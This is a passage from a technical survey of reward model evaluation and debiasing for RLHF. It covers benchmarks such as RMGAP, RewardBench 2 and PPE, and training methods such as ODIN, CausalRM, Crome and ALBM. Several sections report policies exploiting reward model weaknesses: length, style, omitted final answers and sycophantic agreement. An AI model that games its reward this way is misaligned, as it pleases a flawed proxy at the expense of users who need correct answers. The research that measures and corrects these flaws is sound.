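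Researchers often leave out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both exclude it because it doesn't suit their evaluation method, so their RewardBench 2 results don't directly test for arbitrary preferences. Even published Ties scores may not be comparable. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports 56.86% for Qwen3-32B without written criteria and 82.35% with them. These scores match whole numbers of prompts, 58 and 84 out of 102, which suggests that each prompt was scored pass or fail instead of with the weighted score.

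### Rewarding a style that the user asks for

A lawyer and a teenager who ask what armed robbery means need different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to such differences. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each quality has five levels, and any two answers to the same prompt differ by at least eight levels in total.

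A language model then wrote four new prompts, each meant to make one of the answers the best. In the armed robbery case, a request for a precise legal definition matches a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers matches a long, casual one. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of each prompt, making 12 prompts for every four answers.

The benchmark measures a reward model's sensitivity and consistency. *Sensitivity* is the ability to favour different answers when the user wants different things, measured by accuracy on pairs and on best-of-four selection. *Consistency* is the share of cases in which the model ranks all four answers in exactly the same order for three wordings of one request.

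Consistency means little without sensitivity. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order has 100% consistency. But each answer is the intended one equally often, so the model picks the intended answer 25% of the time and wins 50% of pairs, the same as guessing.

Among the 24 reward model configurations that Zhou and Li tested, the highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best-of-four. Skywork V2 picked the intended answer 46.6% of the time. The 96% score on RM-Bench came from a related model trained on a larger data set, so ignoring an unrequested style and recognising a requested one appear to be separate abilities. Scalar reward models combined accuracy and consistency fairly well, while generative ones tended to gain one at the expense of the other.

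Some of the errors may be in the labels. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20% of the cases. The scoring rule also penalises coarse ratings, because the intended answer must score strictly higher than its rivals, so ties count as failures. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated answers one at a time, it picked the intended answer only 20% of the time, which is below chance. Tied ratings are a likely reason, since Malik and colleagues found that language models often give several answers the same rating.

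Liu and colleagues reported that implicit reward models, which are trained with DPO, did better on RM-Bench than their scalar counterparts. But on RMGAP, a scalar reward model from the Tulu 3 family won 62.7% of pairs and the DPO version won 55.4%. A result about reward model design on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

### Predicting how a trained policy will perform

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model without training a policy on every candidate. Malik and colleagues tested how well this works for best-of-N sampling. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average quality of a model's selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. Ties scores predicted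 quality less well, which Malik and colleagues attribute to none of the seven tests measuring the ability that Ties measures.

They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The next table groups the results.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
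|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones, also built on Tulu 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, with training prompts from another source | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the weak reward models, but it couldn't rank the good ones. Among the nine in the first row, a reward model that scored 49.8 produced as good a policy as one that scored 68.7. The three with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

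Other benchmarks share this weakness. Liu and colleagues claim that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the performance of policies trained with PPO. Malik and colleagues also ran their 17 reward models on RM-Bench. Without the three weak models, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and PPO results is −0.72, mostly because the three reward models built on Llama have the highest scores and the worst policies. Adding back the weak models would make the correlation positive, so the result depends heavily on which reward models a study includes.

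The reward models built on Llama were the best at picking from 16 of the starting policy's answers, so misjudging those answers doesn't explain their failure. They fail only when PPO changes the policy, and with it the answers they have to judge. A benchmark's answers are fixed in advance, so they can't include those that a policy will produce only after training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model as it is.

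*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, used human votes to judge the trained policies. One part of its benchmark, PPE, contains 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

PPE also includes a baseline that scores answers by length alone. On the harder prompts in the voting data, this baseline matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than Nemotron (59.3%) or the OffsetBias model (59.1%). On the correctness data, its average accuracy was 46%, compared with 61% for Nemotron and 64% for the OffsetBias model. A reward model can therefore get a respectable score on a test based on votes without assessing content.

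Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts to see which scores predict a good policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each set of choices and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Four of the policies scored no higher than the original Llama model. One of those four was trained on the choices of Nemotron, which had the best hard accuracy in the RM-Bench table above.

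Accuracy on the voting data was the best predictor of the policies' ranking. This is partly because the same kind of user supplied both the test labels and the final votes, so any shared taste for length and formatting affected both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ranking for style, the correlations with the voting data fell slightly, while those with the correctness data did not change. Correctness tests may therefore be the safer guide for a developer who doesn't want to train a policy to please users through style.

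A reward model's lowest category scores predicted the outcome better than its average score did. When Frick and colleagues gave the lowest scores the most weight, accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.80, which fits their view that a policy can exploit any weak area. But with only nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations they calculated.

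Frick and colleagues' more encouraging results are consistent with the PPO experiments. In their study, the reward models scored only answers from the original language model, as in best-of-N sampling, and not answers the policy wrote after its training began.

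## Training methods meant to separate content from surface

A standard reward model combines everything it has learned about an answer into one score, and its training loss depends only on that score. Since 2023, researchers have tried two main ways to separate content from surface features. Some methods give surface features their own part of the network during training and remove that part afterwards. Others keep the usual network and add training pairs in which style alone can't explain why one answer is preferred. Most tests of these methods concern answer length.

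### A second network that learns the shortcut

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train two reward models together with a technique called *product of experts*. The main expert is a language model with about seven billion parameters. The bias expert has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent its input text. A small network with noisy input should learn crude patterns such as length and miss most of the meaning.

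Let Δ<sub>main</sub> and Δ<sub>bias</sub> be the leads that the two experts give the chosen answer. In its standard form, the technique makes the probability of the labeler's choice

$$P = \sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}})$$

Training adjusts both experts to raise this probability, and the push on the main expert is proportional to 1 − *P*. Suppose the main expert still scores two answers equally and the bias expert gives the longer one a two-point lead. The push is 0.12 if the labeler chose the longer answer (*P* = 0.88) and 0.88 if the labeler chose the shorter one (*P* = 0.12). A reward model trained alone would get a push of 0.5 in either case. The main expert therefore learns mostly from choices that length doesn't explain.

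Before policy training, Shen and colleagues discard the bias expert and use only the main expert's score. The table shows their results on HH-RLHF for policies built on three language models.

| Language model | Correlation of score with length, standard | Same, product of experts | Answer length before PPO | After PPO, standard | After PPO, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
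| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correlation with length fell in all three cases, though only slightly for LLaMA. The effect on answer length was clearest for Alpaca, where PPO lengthened answers by 34% with the standard reward model and by 14% with the main expert. Human judges gave the Alpaca policy trained with the main expert 57.5% of the points against the one trained with the standard model, counting a tie as half a point. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison used a limited number of samples.

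The loss has no term for length, so the bias expert learns whatever a small network can extract from noisy text. In a separate test at four network sizes, its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. Either surface cues predicted the choices almost as well as the full text did, or the bias expert had learned a good deal about content despite the noise. If it had learned about content, discarding it would also discard some of that knowledge.

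### Two heads on one representation

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tell the network explicitly which feature to separate. One language model computes a representation of the prompt and answer, and two linear output layers, or *heads*, turn it into a quality score *r*<sub>Q</sub> and a length score *r*<sub>L</sub>. The ranking loss uses their sum:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

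The sum lets the length head account for choices that follow length, much as the bias expert does, so the quality head doesn't have to. The ranking loss alone wouldn't determine which head does which job. Chen and colleagues therefore add the term

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

where ℓ is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score rises in a straight line with length and the quality head's score is uncorrelated with it.

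A further term, the absolute value of the product **W**<sub>Q</sub>**W**<sub>L</sub><sup>T</sup>, penalises overlap between the two heads' weights so that the heads use different directions in the representation. The researchers also normalise the weights, because setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy this term and remove the correlation between its score and length, but would make the score useless. They remove the length head before policy training.

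The reward models started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and were trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. Labelers chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, no overlap penalty | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
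| Two heads, with overlap penalty | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Accuracy on the two kinds of pair changed much less than the correlation did. When the rejected answer was longer, the full version of ODIN still ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. These figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all test pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model.

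A reward model's scores can have no correlation with length even if the model usually gives the longer answer a higher score, because the correlation is calculated over answers to many prompts, while a ranking compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1 and 4, and answers of 400 and 500 words to another score 0 and 3. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores higher.

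The loss ignores a constant added to all the scores for one prompt, so a network could cancel the overall correlation between score and length by lowering its scores on prompts that usually get long answers. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would rule this out. ODIN's remaining preference for longer answers may also be partly justified, if those answers contain more useful information. A test with equally informative answers of different lengths could check this.

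ODIN nevertheless improved the policies. The judge, GPT-4, may rate longer answers higher, so Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at similar answer lengths. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the standard reward model at lengths of about 210 tokens or more. This held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, even though training with the standard reward model used length penalties, limits on extreme scores and a larger tuning budget.

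Eight college students also compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three matched lengths. They preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty, and the preference grew with length. This is better evidence than a comparison in which one policy writes more, but it is weak evidence about correctness. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, policies trained with the two reward models and matched for answer length scored within a point of each other.

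*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming a linear relation between length and reward, or for not describing the relation at all. It uses a small additional model to learn the shape of the relation, and reports improvements with best-of-N sampling and DPO. The linear assumption may not have hurt ODIN much in its own tests, because the rank correlation between length and reward, which also detects curved trends, disappeared along with the linear correlation.

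ODIN leaves layout, tone and every other surface feature except length in the quality head. Even if that head's score no longer rewards length, a policy trained on it can still exploit one of these other features.

### Causal and non-causal factors

CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues developed from the causal graph described earlier, doesn't require a developer to name the unwanted feature. An encoder converts the language model's representation *h* into 128 causal factors *z*<sub>c</sub>, meant to hold what determines an answer's quality, and 512 non-causal factors *z*<sub>nc</sub>, meant to hold the rest. The reward head takes only the causal factors as input.

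The encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,\big(L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + L_{\text{KL}}^{nc}\big) + 0.001\,L_{\text{rec}} - 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

The terms work as follows:

- *L*<sub>pref</sub> is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the score from the causal factors.
- The two *L*<sub>KL</sub> terms put a price on information. The encoder adds random noise to every factor, and these terms grow as the result departs from pure noise.
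- *L*<sub>rec</sub> is the error made when a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from both sets of factors. It discourages the encoder from discarding information that the reward head doesn't need.
- *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the error of an adversarial head that tries to predict the labeler's choice from the non-causal factors alone.

The minus sign before the last term means that the encoder and the adversarial head are trained in opposite directions. Training improves the head's predictions, but a *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the head's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep anything that helps predict a choice out of the non-causal factors.

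This penalises leakage in only one direction. The adversarial head keeps information about preferences out of the non-causal factors, which the reward head ignores. The harmful leak is length or tone entering the causal factors, which the reward head uses. Only the penalty on information limits that leak, and it applies equally to length and to correctness. If length helps predict the labels, as in the regression example, including it in the causal factors can improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, and the adversarial term will tend to push it out of the non-causal ones.

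Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered if surface features are distributed differently across several environments and the learned causal factors have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's loss has no term that enforces the second assumption, so the proof doesn't establish that training will separate the factors, and the case for the method depends on its test results.

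In the hardest test, the researchers added a false cue to the HH-RLHF training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, so it was unrelated to which answer was chosen.

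In other tests, the researchers grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. They also replaced the final answers in correct solutions with wrong ones and counted how often the score fell. InfoRM, an earlier method, penalizes the information it retains but has only one set of factors.

| Reward model | Accuracy with the planted phrase | Variation in score across lengths | Score fell when the final answer became wrong |
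|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | not given as a number | 65.0% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 0.14 | 29.1% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 0.12 | not tested |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 0.03 | 86.1% |

The planted phrase lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points compared with ordinary training, and CausalRM's by only 1.7. CausalRM did better than its loss would suggest, because the phrase was an excellent predictor during training. Removing the adversarial head lowered CausalRM's accuracy on this test by 3.3 points, while removing both penalties on information lowered it to 46.0%. Compression therefore seems to matter more than the adversarial head, though Yang and colleagues' results don't explain why compression filtered out such a useful cue.

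The length test is fairer than most because all its solutions were correct, so there was less reason for scores to vary with length. It also tested the reverse of the usual bias toward long answers, since the other reward models tended to give long solutions lower scores.

Changing a correct final answer to a wrong one tests whether a reward model is sensitive to content. InfoRM's score fell in fewer than a third of these cases, even though it ranked 66.1% of the mathematics pairs from familiar sources correctly, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%.

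Training a policy on InfoRM's score lowered the share of these problems that the policy solved from 66.9% to 48.0%. Its solutions often broke off or omitted the required final answer. The policy trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8%, and the one trained with CausalRM solved 74.0%. When a reward model's score barely depends on the final answer, a policy has little incentive to supply one. The edits revealed this weakness, which accuracy on ordinary pairs had not shown.

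CausalRM's gains on ordinary pairs were smaller, about two points on familiar mathematics data and three on unfamiliar dialogue data. Its additional parts lengthened training only from 6.2 hours to 6.5.

### Pairs that style cannot explain

RRM ("robust reward model"), a method from 2024, adds comparisons to the training data that include answers written for other prompts. For example, an answer about autumn leaves keeps its length, layout and tone when paired with a question about Australia's capital, but its content is now irrelevant. The new comparison reveals when a reward model mistakenly gives such an answer a high score for its style.

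Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also change the answers themselves. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse in one of them. The better version becomes the chosen answer. Crome also adds pairs labeled as ties, which train the reward model to score both answers equally.

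The invented example below shows one content pair and two ways to make a tie for the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?"

| Kind of pair | Prompt | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed content | Why does bread dough rise? | "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps." | "Yeast gives off oxygen, which the dough traps." | first is better |
| Changed surface | Why does bread dough rise? | "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps." | "Great question! The yeast produces **carbon dioxide**, and the dough holds it in." | tie |
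| Unrelated prompt | How many strings does a violin have? | "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps." | "Yeast gives off oxygen, which the dough traps." | tie |

The content pairs use the ordinary loss. If Δ is the gap between the two scores in a tie, the loss for that pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of one point and 1.55 for a gap of three.

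The main version of Crome places pairs of answers under unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, which requires no surface edits. Srivastava and colleagues prefer this method because rewriting an answer's surface can accidentally change its content. The ties also help when a change in content changes the surface too. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the content pair alone could teach the reward model to favour length. The tie discourages this by giving the same two answers equal scores under a prompt to which neither is relevant.

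The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers. They kept only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
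| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from the safety prompts. RRM scored higher on Chat Hard, although its pairs are simpler to make. The gain of more than five points that the Crome paper emphasises comes from a different kind of reward model, which takes both answers as input and picks one.

Srivastava and colleagues also reconstructed 23 of the transformations in reWordBench, the benchmark of rewritten answers. With the reward model that reads both answers together, Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of them. However, the transformations still reduced its accuracy by 19.8% relative to the original text, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore already had much of its lead before the text was transformed.

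All versions with ties outperformed a version trained only on the original and content pairs. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the highest average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from a version that rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping much of the rejected answer's style.

Relevant ties helped more with rewritten answers, plausibly because a network trained on ties only under unrelated prompts could learn to score irrelevant answers equally but still favour longer ones among relevant answers. Counterfactual invariance requires equal scores under relevant prompts too. A tie between two good answers to the same question trains this directly, provided that the rewrite keeps the content the same.

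Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to select answers from Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4 as judge. When each reward model chose from four answers, Crome's selections beat the standard reward model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. When each chose from 32, Crome's selections won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. There were fewer ties with 32 answers, but Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties in both cases.

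Crome doesn't seem to depend on knowledge specific to Gemini. When the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the new answers, Crome averaged 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for standard training. But it does depend on a language model to identify what makes an answer better. If that model hasn't learned that yeast produces carbon dioxide, it may mislabel the pair.

### Paraphrase-consistency training and counterfactual fine-tuning

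Wu and colleagues, who created reWordBench, tried a simpler remedy. They paraphrased answers automatically and added a penalty to the loss when an answer and its paraphrase received different scores. On Chat Hard, transformations lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 16.5 points, and the penalty cut that drop roughly in half. It also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. When the reward models were used to select answers or to train the model writing them, the answers obtained with the new one won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained with the standard one.

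The penalty applies to each answer's score, not the order of two answers, so it can reduce biases that don't show up in ranking accuracy. But only the ordinary preference loss keeps the reward model sensitive to content, and if the penalty is too strong, the model may respond less to small but important edits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual fine-tuning, giving a reward model extra training on synthetic pairs designed to counter the biases they had measured. Kim and colleagues applied a similar approach to length alone. Counterfactual fine-tuning can train a reward model to score the version with more padding or jargon lower, whereas paraphrase training treats the two versions as equally good.

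Counterfactual fine-tuning halved the average gap between how often the reward model and people favoured an attribute, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement with people's verdicts on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same. The reward model's average preferences moved closer to people's, but it still often failed to identify when people would accept a particular style.

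Which way to correct a reward model also depends on the attribute. Penalising padding and jargon matched people's choices, but people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did, so training a model to reject lists would have moved it away from human preferences.

### When length matters

The main criticism of separating length from quality is that users sometimes want a longer answer. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast the request "Explain to me like I'm five", which calls for detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which calls for a short answer. They argue that suppressing length equally for both lowers accuracy where length is useful.

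ALBM's developers compared their method with ODIN and length balancing, which evens out the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. They used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions, and divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures on length-sensitive pairs | Failures on length-neutral pairs |
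|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive pairs. But they greatly reduced failures on the other group, where the standard reward model had done worse than guessing.

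These results need careful interpretation because Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what the prompts asked for. If labelers chose the longer answer in most of the length-sensitive pairs, any method that weakens a preference for length will get more of those pairs wrong. Labelers presumably chose some of the longer answers because of useful detail and others because of padding.

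A reward model without a length preference should fail about equally often on both groups if their content is equally hard to judge. After correction, the failure rate was six or seven percentage points higher on length-sensitive pairs. Together with the slightly negative correlations, this gap suggests some overcorrection, but much less than the doubled failure rate implies.

The fall in overall accuracy is also ambiguous because, as in the regression example, a reward model that stops using length can lose accuracy without getting worse at judging content. Accuracy does not always fall, and in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests ODIN raised it slightly, from 67.9% to 68.8% on familiar data. Correctness determined the labels in those tests, so suppressing length removed less information that was useful for predicting them.

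Bu and colleagues also trained policies, which gives more direct evidence of overcorrection. The policy's answers averaged 198 tokens before this training, 261 after training with the standard reward model, and 125 after training with the length-balanced one. With GPT-4o as judge, the length-balanced policy won 25% of comparisons against the standard policy and lost 45%. ODIN's policy, whose answers averaged 206 tokens, won 28% and lost 31%. It lost more often than it won on the length-sensitive group and did the opposite on the other group.

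ALBM, short for adaptive length bias mitigation, is Bu and colleagues' answer to the problem. It keeps ODIN's quality and length heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. The final score is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

where *p*(*x*) is the third head's output, which sets how much length should count for that prompt. For example, with *p* = 0.5, a two-point lead from the length head adds one point to the final score. With *p* = 0, length adds nothing. ODIN discards the length score before policy training, but ALBM keeps it and varies its weight. The additional head increased the time needed to score an answer by only 0.75%.

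ALBM was slightly more accurate than the standard reward model, and its failures on length-sensitive pairs fell between those of the standard model and ODIN. Its policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, and it won 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 28%. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bu and colleagues didn't match the policies' answer lengths in this comparison. Among the policies trained with the three corrected reward models, the one with the longest answers did best and the one with the shortest did worst, so GPT-4o's preference for longer answers may have contributed to the results. That preference can't explain all of them, because ALBM's policy beat the standard policy, whose answers were longer.

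To check whether the third head responded to differences between prompts, the researchers used questions from forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured the reward model's accuracy after lengthening the chosen answer and shortening the rejected one, then after doing the reverse. The gap between the two results shows how much length affects the ranking. Across the forums, ALBM's gap followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

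This shows that ALBM can reproduce differences in people's preference for length, but not that those preferences are justified. Readers may reward length on legal questions because a full answer needs more detail, or because they can't judge the law and treat length as a sign of expertise. Either way, the third head would learn a high weight for length. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask people to choose between concise and padded answers with the same content, separately for each kind of prompt.

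## Editing reward models after training

The final layer of a scalar reward model computes the score by multiplying each number in the internal representation *h* by a fixed weight and adding up the results. After training, researchers can change the numbers or the weights and see how the score changes. Rewriting an answer can show that length affects the score, but editing inside the network can also show which part of its activity produces the effect and whether removing that part damages anything else.

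### Removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for each bias as a direction in *h*, meaning a pattern of numbers that rise and fall together. For length, they took long and short correct solutions to the same arithmetic questions, averaged *h* over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}$$

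Dividing by the size of the difference scales *p* to length 1. Since both groups answer the same questions correctly, topic and correctness should largely cancel out. The edit then subtracts the part of each answer's representation that lies along *p*:

$$h_{\text{edited}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1 it removes that part completely. If the final layer has weights *w*, the score becomes

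$$r_{\text{edited}} = r - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

Here *p*·*h* is the network's internal measure of how long-winded the answer is, and *w*·*p* is the number of points the final layer adds for each unit of that measure. Suppose *p*·*h* is 4 for a long solution and 1 for a short one, and *w*·*p* is −0.5. The long solution then loses 1.5 points relative to the short one, and the edit cancels that loss.

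The edit works like a length penalty that uses the network's internal estimate of length instead of a character count. The reward model's weights determine the penalty's size and sign, so the same procedure can correct a preference for long answers or for short ones. If *w*·*p* is zero, the edit has no effect, even if the direction tracks length accurately.

### Long and short solutions to the same problem

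Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork V2 family, one comes from Malik and colleagues' work on RewardBench 2 ("RB2" below), and the oldest is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each arithmetic problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one wrong solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words). Llama then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words.

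The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | Same, after | Long correct solution, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 0.6B) | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 8B) | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
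| RB2 (Llama 8B) | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. Its accuracy was at chance when the solutions were about equally long, and reached 83.7% only when the correct solution was longer. Removing the length direction left accuracy at chance in both cases, which suggests that length was its only useful cue.

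The four newer models penalised verbosity. RB2's accuracy fell 25 percentage points when the correct solution was made longer, and the edit recovered 19 of them. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because few people want 477 words on a school arithmetic problem, and Llama may have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions. Still, a reward model should rank a correct solution above a wrong one, even when the correct one is tediously long.

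Whether a reward model favors or penalizes longer answers depends on the test data. On JudgeBiasBench, lengthening the worse answer reversed 15.5% of the correct rankings of the same Skywork V2 model built on Llama. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all five models rose with answer length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so part of the rise may reflect better content in longer answers. The edit cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised RB2's from 0.37 to 0.44. RB2's increase would be expected if the edit cancelled a penalty on length, but it makes the model look more biased on the pooled measure.

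In ordinary best-of-N selection, the arithmetic bias had little effect on the newer models. When each reward model chose among 64 solutions by a small Llama model, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounted for all of that gain, rising from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Before the edit, the newer models' scores were almost uncorrelated with length among solutions to the same question, so these solutions didn't trigger the weakness found in the controlled test.

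### Hedged answers

The same method applies to hedging. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points over four sets of questions. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the edit, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

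The edit also revealed a sensible pattern that a blanket penalty on hedging had hidden, in which the reward model penalizes a hedge less when it can't tell which answer is right. Before the edit, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. Whether the model could identify the correct answer itself made little difference. After the edit, the direct version scored higher in 59% to 74% of cases on questions the model got right, and in 23% to 51% on questions it got wrong.

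Removing too much of a direction can also remove useful information. Another test added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama. Removing only half (α = 0.5) left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. The directions contained information about correctness as well as a preference for confident wording.

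### Biases that resist the edit

Fein and colleagues distinguish biases that a linear edit largely corrects (length, hedging and the position of an option in a list) from those it doesn't (agreement with the user and a preference for particular language models' styles). Even in the first group, results vary between models. On multiple-choice arithmetic, the edit reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but left it at about 7.6 for the Skywork model built on Llama.

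To test agreement, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. The reward models followed a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing the agreement direction reduced this in many tests but also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion. On one set of questions, the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 36.5% of cases before the edit and 16.0% after it. Correct suggestions fixed 57.0% of the model's mistakes before the edit and 16.8% after it.

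This failure follows partly from how the researchers defined the bias. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a direction that represents agreement can't separate those cases from the ones where the user is right. The length test avoided this problem because the extra length never justified a different ranking. If the test had included long answers with useful extra steps, removing the length direction might have failed in the same way.

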